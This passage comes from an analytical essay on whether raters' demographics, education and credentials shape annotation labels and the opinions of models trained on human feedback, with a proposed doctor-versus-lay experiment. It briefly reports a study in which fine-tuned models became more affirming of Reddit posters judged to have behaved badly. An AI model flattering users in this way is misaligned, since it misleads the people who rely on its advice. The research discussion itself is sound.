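The gap on the mixed labels was highly significant, and Al Kuwatly and colleagues took it as evidence that the two groups perceive attacks differently. The table fits that reading badly. The classifiers trained on the less educated raters' labels caught more of the attacks and were better at predicting everyone's labels, including those of the more educated raters. If the groups held different standards, each group's classifiers should be best at predicting that group's own labels. Perhaps the less educated raters marked more comments as attacks and so gave the classifiers more examples to learn from, which would be a fairly mild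 difference in labelling. Also, all 20 classifiers in a group learned from the same comments, so the significance test shows that the result is repeatable on those comments but is much weaker evidence about other comments or other people.

In *NLPositionality*, Santy, Liang and colleagues (2023) examined whose judgments existing datasets resemble. They had 1,096 volunteers from 87 countries judge 600 items from two datasets, one about socially acceptable behaviour and one about hate speech. They then correlated each demographic group's average judgments of the items with the original labels. They concluded that the datasets agreed best with people who were Western, white, young and college-educated.

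The labels in the dataset on acceptable behaviour correlated most strongly with ratings from people with a college education (0.74) and least with ratings from people who had been to professional school (0.53). Professional school, which in the US usually means law, medicine or something similar, is the closest thing to a credential in these studies. Taken at face value, the correlations imply that professionals agree with the dataset less than people who never reached high school do.

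Much of this is probably an effect of group size. College-educated volunteers gave about 15 ratings per item, and those from professional school about 1.5. An average of 15 people is steadier than the opinion of one or two, so it will correlate better with anything. The formula that gave the reliability of an average of several psychiatrists can provide a rough correction here. For each group, it gives the reliability of the average from the number of ratings and how well the group's members agreed. The correlation that a very large group would have is then about

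reported correlation / √(reliability of the group's average)

| Education | Ratings per item | Reported correlation | Corrected correlation (rough) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before high school | 1.4 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| High school | 7.3 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| College | 15.0 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Graduate school | 3.7 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| PhD | 2.4 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Professional school | 1.5 | 0.53 | 0.75 |

The corrected figures could easily be off by 0.05 or more, especially for the smallest groups, which may not have rated every item. But they no longer show the steep ranking, or any clear pattern by education. Age also complicates the comparison, because about a third of the ratings came from people aged 10 to 20, many of whom had not finished their schooling.

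Most of these studies used comments and tweets, but *DICES Dataset* (2023) used conversations with a chatbot. Its purpose was to record how different populations judge a chatbot's safety, which earlier work on safety had mostly neglected. According to *SimBench* (2025), a later collection that reuses the data, the larger of the two parts of DICES has 990 conversations in which people tried to provoke the chatbot. A pool of 173 raters from the US and India, balanced by gender and country, judged the last reply in each, with about 72 responses per question. In one conversation, a user says he is fine, and the chatbot replies that he doesn't have to talk to it if he doesn't want to. The raters had to say whether this reply was unsafe for any reason.

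Seventy-two ratings of one reply are enough to show a real split among raters, unlike the three to five in a typical dataset. The data also record each rater's education, but dividing 173 people by country, age, gender and education leaves only a handful in each combination. Adding conversations does not help, because it adds ratings without adding raters. The thousands of ratings in POPQUORN did not help for the same reason.

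### Experts by experience

Some studies compared raters who differed in expertise. In 2016, Zeerak Waseem compared feminist and antiracist activists, who served as the experts, with amateurs not selected for any particular knowledge. According to Goyal and colleagues, the amateurs were more likely to mislabel content as racist or sexist. Al Kuwatly and colleagues report that systems trained on the experts' labels outperformed those trained on the amateurs'.

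The activists saw racism less often than other people did, though one might have expected the opposite. This suggests skill, since someone who knows the subject can tell a slur from a quotation of one. But saying that the other raters "mislabel" text assumes that the activists were right. Activists also tend to have strong convictions, so different values could explain some of the difference, and a comparison that treats the experts' labels as correct cannot show whether they do. Expert labels can also have faults. Goyal and colleagues cite later work by Davidson and others, in which a classifier trained on expert labels flagged tweets resembling Black users' language as sexist nearly twice as often as tweets resembling white users' language.

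*Annotating Twitter Data from Vulnerable Populations* (Patton, Blandfort and colleagues, 2019) came closer to explaining why experts and others disagree. The researchers wanted to train software to detect aggression and grief in posts by young people connected with gangs in Chicago. Through a local violence-prevention organisation, they hired two experts: a community member in his early twenties and an outreach worker in her late twenties. The experts and two women studying for a master's degree in social work labelled the same 1,851 tweets, all with images.

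The students had more training for the task than the local experts. They learned about the area's history and gang rivalries, spent a week observing 20 of the Twitter users, and practised on 100 posts with feedback. The researchers did not teach the local experts how to define aggression or loss, because they wanted to learn the definitions from the experts.

The experts then explained their labels in interviews. One recognised a handmade card in a photograph as the kind that prisoners make and send, so he or she labelled the post as being about loss. Both recognised the faces in a drawing as local rappers who had been killed. They could also tell a hand sign that claims membership of a gang from one that insults the gang. A student without this knowledge would miss what these images mean.

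| Correlation between labels | Aggression | Loss | Substance use |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two students | 0.23 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| The two local experts | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Students and experts | 0.38 | 0.84 | 0.78 |

On loss and substance use, the students' labels matched the experts' well, and the few posts that needed local knowledge barely affected the correlations. On aggression, the students' labels did not match the experts' well, and the students also disagreed with each other. Each group had only two people, so one careless rater could change any of these numbers, and the experts admitted to sometimes picking the wrong label by accident. The interviews are better evidence than the correlations because they contain reasons that someone else could check.

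These are skill gaps, and an explanation would close most of them. But the people with the credential were the less skilled ones, since a recruiter looking for training in social work would have chosen the students. Selecting by race would not have reliably found local knowledge either, because both experts and one of the students were African American. Frey, Patton and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and Inclusion*, similarly argue for treating formerly gang-involved young people as experts, because they understand the local language, culture and events.

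An expert in this sense is someone who reliably notices what others miss, whatever the source of that ability. Knowledge of a neighbourhood is harder to verify than a degree, so Patton and colleagues had to rely on an organisation that knew the people it recommended. A company that hires thousands of raters a month would find this much harder. It could instead test applicants' knowledge directly, including that of physicians, by asking them to explain a few posts whose meaning is known.

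### How much background predicts

If background strongly influenced labels, knowing a rater's background should help predict that rater's labels. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, tested this on five datasets with 2,614 American raters and 147,297 ratings. The datasets included POPQUORN's offensiveness and politeness ratings and the smaller part of DICES, in which 104 people each judged about 350 conversations. The researchers trained a language model, Llama 3, to predict the score a particular person would give a text. One version received only the text. Others also received the rater's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an identification number, or both.

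When the training data included a rater's other judgments, adding the four characteristics improved the model's predictions for that rater. Adding the rater's identification number improved them much more, and adding the characteristics as well as the number gave almost no further improvement. The characteristics were practically useless for predicting the judgments of raters who were not in the training data.

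To find out why these characteristics had helped the model at all, Orlikowski and colleagues separated raters with a unique combination of them from raters who shared a combination with others. The improvement came mostly from the first group. If a dataset contains only one Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree, that description identifies her, so the model can learn how she rates without learning anything general about people like her.

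This finding seriously challenges the studies of 2020 to 2023, many of which presented demographic groups as having distinct perspectives. But in four of the five datasets, the model was trained on ratings from at most a few hundred people, so it had little chance of learning how education affects ratings, even if it does. The researchers also measured accuracy over all the texts together, so a strong effect on a few texts would barely change the result.

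Maurer and colleagues looked for such effects in four datasets of offensive or hateful language, testing characteristics of the raters, features of the texts and combinations of the two. Their method shrinks small and uncertain effects towards zero, so that only the clearer ones survive. In POPQUORN and in a hate speech dataset with 1,385 raters, no characteristic of the raters survived by itself. In a third dataset, from several countries, caring strongly about protecting vulnerable people did. In the fourth, the only characteristics that survived in all three samples were the rater's attitudes to the particular comment, namely whether they were fine with seeing it and whether they thought it should be removed.

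Those two attitudes are so close to the rating that they explain little. A person who wants a comment taken down will naturally call it toxic, but that doesn't explain why they want it taken down. Combinations of rater traits and comment content are more informative. In POPQUORN, for example, hateful words raised older raters' scores more than younger raters' scores, so an age gap may appear only on comments with slurs.

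### Small averages and contested comments

An invented example shows how an average can hide such differences. Graduates and non-graduates rate 1,000 comments from 1 to 5, and agree on 900 of them. On 60 comments the graduates' average is 1.5 points higher, and on the other 40 it is 1.5 points lower. The average difference is

(60 × 1.5 − 40 × 1.5) / 1,000 = 0.03 points

A difference of 0.03 points would seem negligible, but if a developer removes every comment that scores above 3, a difference of 1.5 points decides whether many of the 100 contested comments are kept. The conservative raters in Sap and colleagues' study were more lenient on one kind of post and stricter on another, so they would produce this pattern in a dataset that contained both kinds.

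In Goyal and colleagues' study, the rater pools' toxicity ratings hardly differed on average. But the African American pool and the control pool differed by at least one point on 12.4% of the comments, with each pool rating some comments as more toxic than the other did. The LGBTQ pool differed from the control pool by that much on 12.5%. About 71% of the comments with such large gaps mentioned one of the identity groups, compared with about half of those on which the pools' averages were identical.

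Chance could account for much of this, because each pool's average for a comment comes from only five people. If individual ratings of a comment typically vary by one point, the averages of two random groups of five will differ by a point or more about 11% of the time. If they vary by 0.6 points, this happens less than 1% of the time. The 12.4% should therefore be compared with the rate found when the control pool is split at random. The 71% is also less striking than it looks, because two thirds of all the comments mentioned one of the groups by design. The example's arithmetic is correct and the data are compatible with it, but the data do not show how many comments divide the pools because of who the raters are.

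Studies of how much variation demographics explain need similar care. Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, cite a 2024 study by Hu and Collier that put the share at under 10% for personal characteristics. This sounds negligible, but consider two groups of equal size whose average scores are 2.75 and 3.25, while individuals within each group typically differ from their group's average by 1.2 points. Knowing someone's group then explains very little:

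0.25² / (0.25² + 1.2²) ≈ 4%

If a developer hires only from the second group, its average rating will still be a quarter of a point too high, no matter how many people it hires. Developers mostly need to know how far the average moves, whereas explained variation measures how well background predicts one person's rating.

### What is left of education

Of the remaining results, the politeness ratings are the most likely to show an effect of education. Maurer and colleagues re-ran only the offensiveness analysis, but raters in both tasks judged about 50 texts each, so the standard errors for politeness might grow by a similar factor. The gap between college graduates and people with a high school education would then be about 2.6 standard errors from zero, and the gap for people with graduate degrees about 1.9. The usual threshold for statistical significance is roughly 2. An effect of 0.14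 points on a five-point scale may well be real, but it is small and uncertain. The reading result needs a similar but smaller correction, because each person answered only ten questions.

The effects are weaker in other datasets. In the hate speech dataset, Maurer and colleagues found that education changed how raters responded to hedges, words that signal a speaker's uncertainty. This was one of 15 effects that survived out of 677 candidates, so it would need to be replicated before anyone relied on it. Brown and colleagues found that three language models agreed with graduates slightly less often on offensiveness and slightly more often on politeness. Education made no significant difference to labels on Wikipedia comments. If graduates do label differently, the direction of the difference depends on the task.

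The direct evidence that education by itself changes labels is therefore weak. It is even weaker as evidence about credentials, because most of these studies did not sample by profession. Their highest education category, usually "graduate degree", groups lawyers with nurses, chemists and secondary school teachers. If lawyers rated a text higher than other people did and nurses rated it lower, the category could show no effect.

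Whether a rater's education changes the labels depends as much on the texts as on the raters. A medical degree gives a doctor no particular view on whether a Reddit comment is rude, but the doctor may have firm habits about when a dizzy patient should call her prescriber. To find those habits in a dataset, researchers would need doctors, other graduates and people without degrees to rate the same medical answers, with enough people in each group to tell whether a difference comes from the profession or from a few strict raters.

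## Do trained models end up closer to educated and professional opinion?

Training could amplify a difference between raters that is too small to show clearly in their labels, so some researchers have looked at finished models instead. In 2023, one team found that an OpenAI model trained on human feedback answered opinion questions more like highly educated Americans than like those with little schooling. Later studies of other models have not found a clear tilt toward educated opinion, and none compares models' answers with those of doctors, lawyers or any other profession.

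### Giving a model an opinion poll

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) used 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 polls by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. Pew records its respondents' backgrounds, so the researchers could work out how each of 60 groups had answered, including people at six levels of education. They put the same questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs and recorded the probability each model gave to each answer.

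They then measured how far a model's probabilities were from a group's answers. If the answers run from 1 ("a great deal") to 4 ("not at all"), the distance is the average number of steps that answers would have to move to turn one set into the other. For a question with N answers,

closeness = 1 − distance / (N − 1)

and a group's score is the average over all the questions. Suppose half of a group answers 1 and half answers 2, while the model always answers 2. Half of the answers have to move one step, so the distance is 0.5 and the closeness is 1 − 0.5/3 = 0.83.

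The table compares davinci, which had only learned to predict text, with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had also trained on human feedback.

| Education | davinci | text-davinci-003 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than high school | 0.801 | 0.684 | −0.117 |
| High school graduate | 0.790 | 0.690 | −0.100 |
| Some college, no degree | 0.790 | 0.700 | −0.090 |
| Associate's degree | 0.789 | 0.699 | −0.090 |
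| College graduate | 0.780 | 0.710 | −0.070 |
| Postgraduate | 0.775 | 0.716 | −0.059 |

The base model, davinci, was closest to people without a high-school diploma, while the feedback-trained model, text-davinci-003, was closest to postgraduates. But text-davinci-003 was further than davinci from every group, including postgraduates. The pattern was the same when the researchers shuffled the order of the answer options. Davinci's closeness scores were then 0.810 for people without a diploma and 0.784 for postgraduates, and text-davinci-003's were 0.664 and 0.703.

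Closeness fell largely because text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer, while people in every group disagree among themselves. In an invented yes-or-no question, 40% of people without a diploma and 60% of postgraduates answer yes. A base model that answers yes 45% of the time scores 0.95 for closeness to people without a diploma and 0.85 for closeness to postgraduates. A trained model that always answers yes scores 0.40 and 0.60. The trained model always gives the postgraduates' majority answer, but it matches their spread of answers less closely than the base model does. Training that turns a narrow majority into a near-certain answer would have this effect.

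The base models' apparent closeness to the opinions of less educated people may also be misleading. The highest scores in the education table belong to ada, a much smaller base model than davinci. Ada scored 0.835 for people without a diploma and 0.800 for postgraduates, but it is unlikely to be the best model of American opinion. A model that can barely parse a question may spread its probability over all the answers, which would bring it closest to whichever group is most evenly divided.

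The education gap in text-davinci-003 was small. The difference between the top and bottom groups was 0.032, or about a tenth of a step on a question with four answers. The gap between liberal and very conservative respondents was larger, at 0.060. Education and politics are correlated in the United States, and the researchers compared groups on one characteristic at a time, so some of the education gap may reflect political differences.

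The two models are also not a clean before-and-after pair, because OpenAI developed text-davinci-003 from text-davinci-002, which it had built on a different base model, code-davinci-002. The reversal already appears in text-davinci-002 (0.750 for people without a diploma, 0.766 for postgraduates), which OpenAI had trained to imitate human-written answers. Two other tuned models, AI21's j1-grande-v2-beta and OpenAI's text-ada-001, remained closest to less educated people. Human feedback therefore did not always produce the reversal, and the people who wrote example answers could have contributed to it as much as the people who ranked answers.

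Santurkar and colleagues noticed that the groups whose opinions were closest to those of OpenAI's tuned models resembled InstructGPT's raters, who were mostly young graduates. They cautioned that nobody could confirm the connection because OpenAI had not published the data or the workforce behind its commercial models. Another reason to doubt it is that most of the raters whose nationality is known were not American, and a graduate in Manila may not share an American graduate's views on gun control.

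### Later models

OpenAI has since retired these models. Newer evidence comes from open models, which researchers can download and inspect. Yang (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested seven open reward models, using data gathered mostly in the third quarter of 2024. Yang had each model score every possible answer to 493 of the Pew questions, converted the scores into probabilities, and compared these with the answers of the same 60 groups.

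The reward models came closest to people from the American South with less formal education, the opposite of what one would expect if educated raters had moved them towards educated opinion. But the average correlation between two reward models' rankings of the education groups was only 0.42, compared with 0.83 for political parties and 0.91 for income groups. The result is therefore poor evidence that the models share a tilt towards either more or less educated opinion.

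Yang's method may also favour divided groups, for the same reason that ada scored so well. If a reward model scores one of two answers 0.2 points higher, the conversion gives probabilities of 55% and 45%, which look like an evenly split public. A chatbot trained on those scores with β at 0.2, starting from even odds, would choose the favoured answer 73% of the time, so the converted probabilities can understate how opinionated the chatbot becomes.

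A reward model's scores depend on its starting language model as well as its raters. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that reward models give slightly higher scores to text written by the language model they were built from. Two developers who bought identical ratings but started from different language models could therefore end up with reward models that score answers somewhat differently.

Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, tested four chat models, from the Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 3 families, against 13 groups of Americans, three of them defined by education. They counted how often a model's preferred answer to a survey question was also the group's most common answer. They then trained a copy of each model for each group, using pairs of replies in which the better one argued for the group's most common answer, and tested the copies on about 265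 questions left out of the training. Averaging their results over the four models gives:

| Group | Match before training | Match after training |
|---|---|---|
| High school or less | 39% | 45% |
| Some college | 41% | 48% |
| College degree or more | 40% | 48% |
| Republicans | 35% | 42% |
| Democrats | 40% | 53% |

Before this extra training, the chat models matched all three education groups about equally well. The training brought the models closer to each group. Their match with the college group improved by 1.2 points more than their match with the high-school group, with a margin of error from −3.4 to 5.9. The difference by political party was much clearer. All four models matched Democrats better before the training, and their match with Democrats also improved more.

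The training also changed how the models responded to people in unrelated situations. The researchers collected Reddit posts by people whom the community judged to have behaved badly towards someone. Models affirmed these posters more when they had learned the survey answers of more educated groups. The researchers trained each copy only once, so the pattern needs replication. If it holds, training on one set of opinions can alter a model's advice on something quite different.

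These models have fewer than 10 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial systems, so the results may not carry over to those systems. They were also trained on survey answers rather than ratings. People answering a survey about gun laws give their own opinions, but a rater choosing between two replies about gun laws may well prefer a clear and fair reply to one that matches their opinion.

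### The same models, different raters

A model can resemble a group even if that group's ratings didn't cause the resemblance. A better test is to train copies of one model on different people's ratings, as Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five answers on a five-point scale for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, which gave 27,375 ratings. The prompts all concerned gender, and the answers came from a model without safety training so that raters would see some objectionable ones.

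The researchers then fine-tuned seven models on the ratings of one group at a time, with equal numbers of ratings from the groups they compared. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on preferences without a separate reward model. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scored the results.

| Whose ratings | Quality measured | Difference between the trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals, compared with conservatives | Emotional awareness | 0.049 higher |
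| White raters, compared with Black raters | Emotional awareness | 0.046 higher |
| Women, compared with men | Toxicity | 0.035 lower |

These differences are about 3 to 5 percentage points, and none is likely to be due to chance. They are good evidence that changing the raters can change the model. The experiment did not compare raters by education or occupation, so it does not show whether graduates or professionals would have had a similar effect.

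In all three comparisons, the model trained on the harsher group's ratings scored better. Women had rated the original answers as more toxic than men had. Liberals had found them less emotionally aware than conservatives had, and white raters had found them less so than Black raters had. Raters from a profession with unusually strict standards might affect a model in the same way.

The size of the effects is less certain than their existence. GPT-4o-mini's learned concept of emotional awareness could be closer to the liberal raters' than to the conservatives'. Its scores agreed with those of human experts 85% of the time, but the result depends on which group's concept the experts shared. Each answer also had only about three raters, so liberals and conservatives probably rated somewhat different sets of answers.

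Ali and colleagues found larger effects when they changed how they handled disagreements among raters. The next table shows the change in toxicity compared with models without fine-tuning.

| Treatment of disagreement | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings of each answer | −0.229 |
| Keep the majority's rating | −0.158 |
| Keep one person's rating | −0.146 |
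| Keep only answers on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating instead of only the majority rating made a difference of 0.084, more than twice the difference between women's and men's ratings. The choice of training method had a larger effect. When the researchers trained models on toxicity and emotional awareness together, DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159, while group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning, reduced it by 0.020.

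The amount of data explains part of the disagreement result. Raters disagreed about roughly 85% of the answers, so requiring full agreement discarded most of the data. But quantity cannot explain the whole result, because averaging the ratings worked much better than keeping one person's rating, even though both methods leave one score per answer.

### Other sources of a model's opinions

Even if a current model's opinions did resemble a postgraduate's, they could have come from the text it was trained on before any rater saw it. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled the training texts of three families of open models and used AI classifiers to label each text's political leaning. Most had no clear leaning. Among the rest, left-leaning texts were 1.7 to 6.3 times as common as right-leaning ones, depending on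 the dataset.

The researchers also compared the texts' positions on eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare, with the models' answers, and found an average correlation of 0.88. In OLMo 3, the only family with data from every stage, the correlation was already above 0.9 for the base model. This fits the idea that models pick up opinions from pretraining text and that post-training mostly strengthens them.

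The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks because the positions expressed in the pretraining datasets were very similar, with an average correlation of 0.96 between datasets. A model's answers would therefore probably match a dataset it wasn't trained on almost as well as the one it was. Ceron and colleagues make no causal claim, and they measured political leaning, not the education of the people who wrote the texts. If graduates write a large share of the training text, pretraining could tilt a model towards educated opinion, but nobody has shown this with these data.

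Another possible source is the developer's policy on how its model should discuss politics. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) gave the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B the openings of 84 sentences to complete. The base model completed "Medicare for All would" by predicting a disaster for the American people, while the chat model described the proposal neutrally. On abortion, the base model argued for access as a right, while the chat model summarised arguments on each side. Tam concludes that post-training taught the model a norm of political neutrality.

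Such uniform balance seems more likely to come from a developer's rule than from the raters' own politics, since partisan raters would presumably have rewarded their own side at least some of the time. This is a guess, because Tam did not trace the balance to a particular instruction, and raters could also have preferred balanced answers without being told to.

Tam also suggests that opinion tests may create some of the left-leaning bias that other studies report. A multiple-choice question does not let a model set out both sides, so the answer it picks may be a poor guide to how it talks to users. This is a fair objection to using Pew questions to predict how a model discusses politics, but it is weaker for advice. A user who asks whether to restart an antidepressant tonight needs an answer, and listing arguments on both sides would itself be a choice about how to respond to her.

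By contrast, research on models' attitudes to countries points to post-training. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared base and chat models from seven developers. Each model read about incidents between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's military aircraft, and had to choose which country had acted more justifiably. The researchers swapped the countries' roles and reversed the question to check that the preferences were consistent.

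Most of the base models were close to neutral on China. After post-training, all three models from Western developers had moved against China, and three of the four from Chinese developers had moved in its favour. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 shifted the most, from nearly even odds to favouring China by about 18 to 1.

With only seven developers, the count is not very strong evidence. If each shift were a coin toss, the chance of at least six matching the developer's side would be

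(7 + 1) / 2⁷ = 6.25%

or 12.5% if an equally lopsided result in the other direction also counts. The change in Qwen is far too large to be luck, but the other three Chinese models ended close to neutral or somewhat against China.

The experiment compares models before and after all of post-training, so it does not isolate the effect of raters, despite the paper's title. Post-training can include example answers, human ratings, AI feedback, safety rules and the developer's choice of data. In a Chinese company, Chinese staff may have shaped every one of these, so a shift towards China would look the same whichever step caused it. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that they cannot separate the steps, because developers disclose too little. They also cannot rule out that some base models already had preferences that the test failed to bring out.

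A study of credentials could have the same problem. If a company hired lawyers to rate answers and also had lawyers write its guidelines and rubrics, comparing its model before and after post-training would not show which group of lawyers had changed it.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have trained one model on professionals' preferences and an otherwise identical model on lay people's. *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills* (2025) describes reward models trained to judge counselling replies. Two psychotherapists checked 200 of the AI-generated preference labels and agreed with 88.5% of them on average, but no lay group checked the labels for comparison.

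*TIGER* (2026) comes closer in method, with separate reward models for individual raters of research ideas, some human and some AI. For each of the five raters tested, the reward model trained on that rater's own scores predicted those scores best, after training on only 320 queries. The same comparison would work for groups. If a reward model trained on doctors' choices predicted other doctors' choices no better than one trained on lay people's choices, there would be little point in going on to train chatbots with the two models.

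The full experiment could use several thousand medical questions with two answers to each. Doctors, other graduates and ordinary chatbot users would judge the same pairs under the same instructions. The other graduates should resemble the doctors in age, sex, income and politics. All the doctors, half of the other graduates and half of the users would first read a short explanation of the relevant facts, including those that patients know better than doctors.

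Researchers would then train a copy of one base model on each set of choices and count how often it first sends users like the one with the antidepressant question back to their prescribers. The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Raters | Trained model refers first |
|---|---|
| Doctors | 80% |
| Matched graduates, with the explanation | 55% |
| Matched graduates, without it | 35% |
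| Users, with the explanation | 45% |
| Users, without it | 30% |

The 50-point gap between the models trained by doctors and by uninformed users then divides into three parts:

(80 − 55) + (55 − 45) + (45 − 30) = 25 + 10 + 15

The explanation changed the users' model by 15 points, which is the part due to skill. The 10 points between informed users and informed graduates reflect demographics, including education in general. The remaining 25 points, between doctors and similar people with the same facts, are the best estimate of the effect of professional norms.

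The division between skill and demographics depends partly on the order of the steps. Here the explanation changed the graduates' model by 20 points, so starting from the uninformed graduates would give 20 points for skill and 5 for demographics. Researchers should report both versions. A large difference between them would mean the explanation affects some kinds of people more than others.

The 25 points could also include skill that no short explanation can teach. To test this, researchers could introduce dangerous omissions into some answers. If doctors noticed them and informed graduates did not, part of the 25 points would reflect expertise. Comparing new medical students with experienced doctors would help show whether the rest comes from medical training or from the kind of person who chooses medicine.

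It would also help to ask each rater both which answer is better and which one most users would prefer. *Whose Preferences?* (2024) used a similar pair of questions about fairness and found that education was among the characteristics that predicted raters' own judgments. If a doctor chooses an answer that most users would not, the second question helps establish whether the doctor is knowingly overruling them or may only be mistaken about what they want, which is easier to correct.

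Researchers would need to test the models on questions outside the training set. Questions with checkable answers would measure skill, and cases where the facts are settled but people disagree about when to refer someone or give a warning would measure norms. Questions about diet or tenancy would show whether the doctors' habits had spread to other subjects, and Pew survey questions would show whether the model's general opinions had changed. People from all the groups should judge the results, since a single AI judge might share one group's standards. Each model should also be trained several times, to separate the raters' influence from chance variation between training runs.

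The experiment would also need enough raters in each group. Suppose that individuals within a group typically differ by 20 percentage points in how often they prefer a referral. The standard error of the difference between two groups of n people is then at least

20 × √(2/n)

which is 5.2 points with 30 people in each group and 2.8 points with 100. The smaller study would miss a real 10-point gap about half the time, while the larger one would nearly always find it. At $150 an hour, four hours from each of 100 doctors would cost $60,000, a minor expense for a large developer.

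## When should a credential give a rater more say?

Suppose such an experiment found that doctors' professional norms make a chatbot refer users to their prescribers 25 percentage points more often. That result would measure the doctors' influence but wouldn't show whether they should have it. It might please a developer that hired doctors to make its chatbot cautious, but it would be a problem for one that hired them to find out what patients want.

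### Three roles for a rater

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles that raters can have but developers rarely make explicit. The roles differ most clearly in what the developer should do when it disagrees with a rater.

A rater who acts as an extension of the developer judges answers as the developer would if it had the time. The developer can overrule her if it disagrees, because her task was to reproduce its judgment. A rater who provides evidence may know something the developer does not, such as whether a dose is toxic or what her neighbours find offensive, so her disagreement is a reason for the developer to change its mind. Raters with authority give the developer a reason to act on their judgments even if it still thinks they are wrong, much as a losing party accepts an election result.

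Coyne does not think a single rater can have authority. A group can acquire it if its members are a random or representative selection of the public, and probably only if the developer agrees to let them decide. The group then works like a small legislature.

| Role | Whom to hire | How to check the work | How to combine answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the developer does | Agreement with the developer and with one another | Usually by majority, since disagreement is noise |
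| Evidence about facts | People who know the subject | Agreement with one another | Usually by majority |
| Evidence about people's views | A representative sample, or people who are good at judging public opinion | Not by agreement | Keep the share of raters who hold each view |
| Authority | A random, representative group | Not by agreement | Depends on what is fair, with majority rule as a starting point |

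Consider a developer that wants better answers for tenants facing eviction and hires only lawyers. If the lawyers check whether an answer gives the right deadline for replying to the court, the filter is sound. Three lawyers who are each right 90% of the time will reach a correct majority verdict

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 97.2%

of the time. It would take almost 90 lay raters who are each right 60% of the time to do as well. If a popular myth about deadlines leaves each lay rater right only 40% of the time, a pool of that size will be wrong about 97% of the time, and adding more people will make it worse.

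The Condorcet jury theorem, which both supporters and critics of expert rule cite, assumes that there are two possible answers and that raters make their mistakes independently. In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) add that the theorem requires a correct answer to exist.

Now the developer asks the same lawyers how prominently an answer should advise a tenant to hire a lawyer. If it wants to know what tenants would prefer, requiring a law degree removes nearly everyone who could say. If it wants the raters to decide on the public's behalf, their only claim to do so is that they represent the public, and a group of lawyers doesn't. If it wants them to apply its own policy, a law degree helps only if lawyers share that policy. A company that wants answers to explain the law freely might find lawyers harder to instruct than other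 people.

### Responsibility that stays with the developer

Coyne calls a process self-defeating when its parts work against each other, as when a developer wants raters to reflect community standards but drops those who disagree with its staff. InstructGPT's raters mainly served as an extension of OpenAI's own judgement, yet OpenAI also asked candidates which groups' sensitive speech they could recognise. Coyne counts this as a minor case of self-defeat. That seems too strict, because a developer may itself prefer to avoid what other people find offensive, and would then need raters who can recognise it. Coyne allows for such "nested" preferences elsewhere in the paper.

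Vague instructions also leave raters to decide whose standards to apply. If they are told only to make sure that answers are "helpful, truthful, and harmless", one rater may apply company policy, another the standards of her community, and another her own opinion. Professionals may instead apply the standards of their profession. A nurse, for example, may reasonably assume that the company hired her to do so.

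Coyne's most serious charge is that developers could mislead the public about how much say their raters had. Suppose a company announces that physicians shaped its health answers, when it wrote the criteria itself and kept only the physicians who agreed with its staff. If an answer then harms someone, the physicians seem to share the blame for a decision the company never let them make. Coyne calls this "responsibility laundering" and presents it as a risk, without documenting a case. Credentials probably increase the risk because people already trust doctors to exercise their own judgment. A developer could rule it out by publishing how often its raters disagreed with it and what it did in response.

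### From knowing better to deciding

The usual argument for giving credentialed raters more say is that some answers are better than others, some people know which ones are better, a credential identifies those people, and therefore they should decide.

Few people would deny that some answers to a moral question are better than others, even if they doubt that there is a single right one. In *Democratic Authority*, the political philosopher Estlund (2007) needs only a minimal notion of moral truth: if gender discrimination is unjust, then it is true that it is unjust. Steingrüber and Baum are less sure that every moral question has a single right answer, and they point out that a model must also weigh law and good manners against morality, which gives people even more to disagree about.

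Estlund also accepts that some people know better than others what should be done. The philosopher Peter Singer has argued that moral philosophers have a special claim to know better, because they understand moral concepts and arguments and have plenty of time to think.

Schuster and Kilov (2025) observe in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* that if two dermatologists disagree about a mole, a laboratory can examine a sample of it. Moral judgments can't be checked this way, and philosophers disagree about particular cases, general principles and what morality is, so outsiders have no obvious way to tell which of them to believe.

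Researchers can at least test whether philosophical training makes moral judgments steadier. In *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman gave the same puzzles to 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. In one puzzle, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone flips a switch to divert it towards one person. In another, the only way to save the five is to push a man into the boxcar's path.

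The order of the puzzles affected people's judgments, though it should not have. When the switch came first, 24% of participants rated flipping the switch and pushing as equally good or bad, and when it came second, 45% did. Philosophers were about as susceptible to the order as other academics, and telling people to reflect and making them wait before answering did not help. When the comparison also included a version in which a trapdoor replaces the push, professors who specialised in ethics shifted by 30 points and other philosophers by 10, though that difference could be due to chance.

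Wording had an even larger effect. Participants chose between a plan that would certainly save some people and a gamble that might save everyone or no one. Among the philosophers, 79% gambled when the options were worded in terms of deaths, and 32% did when equivalent options were worded in terms of lives saved. The figures for the other academics were 83% and 43%.

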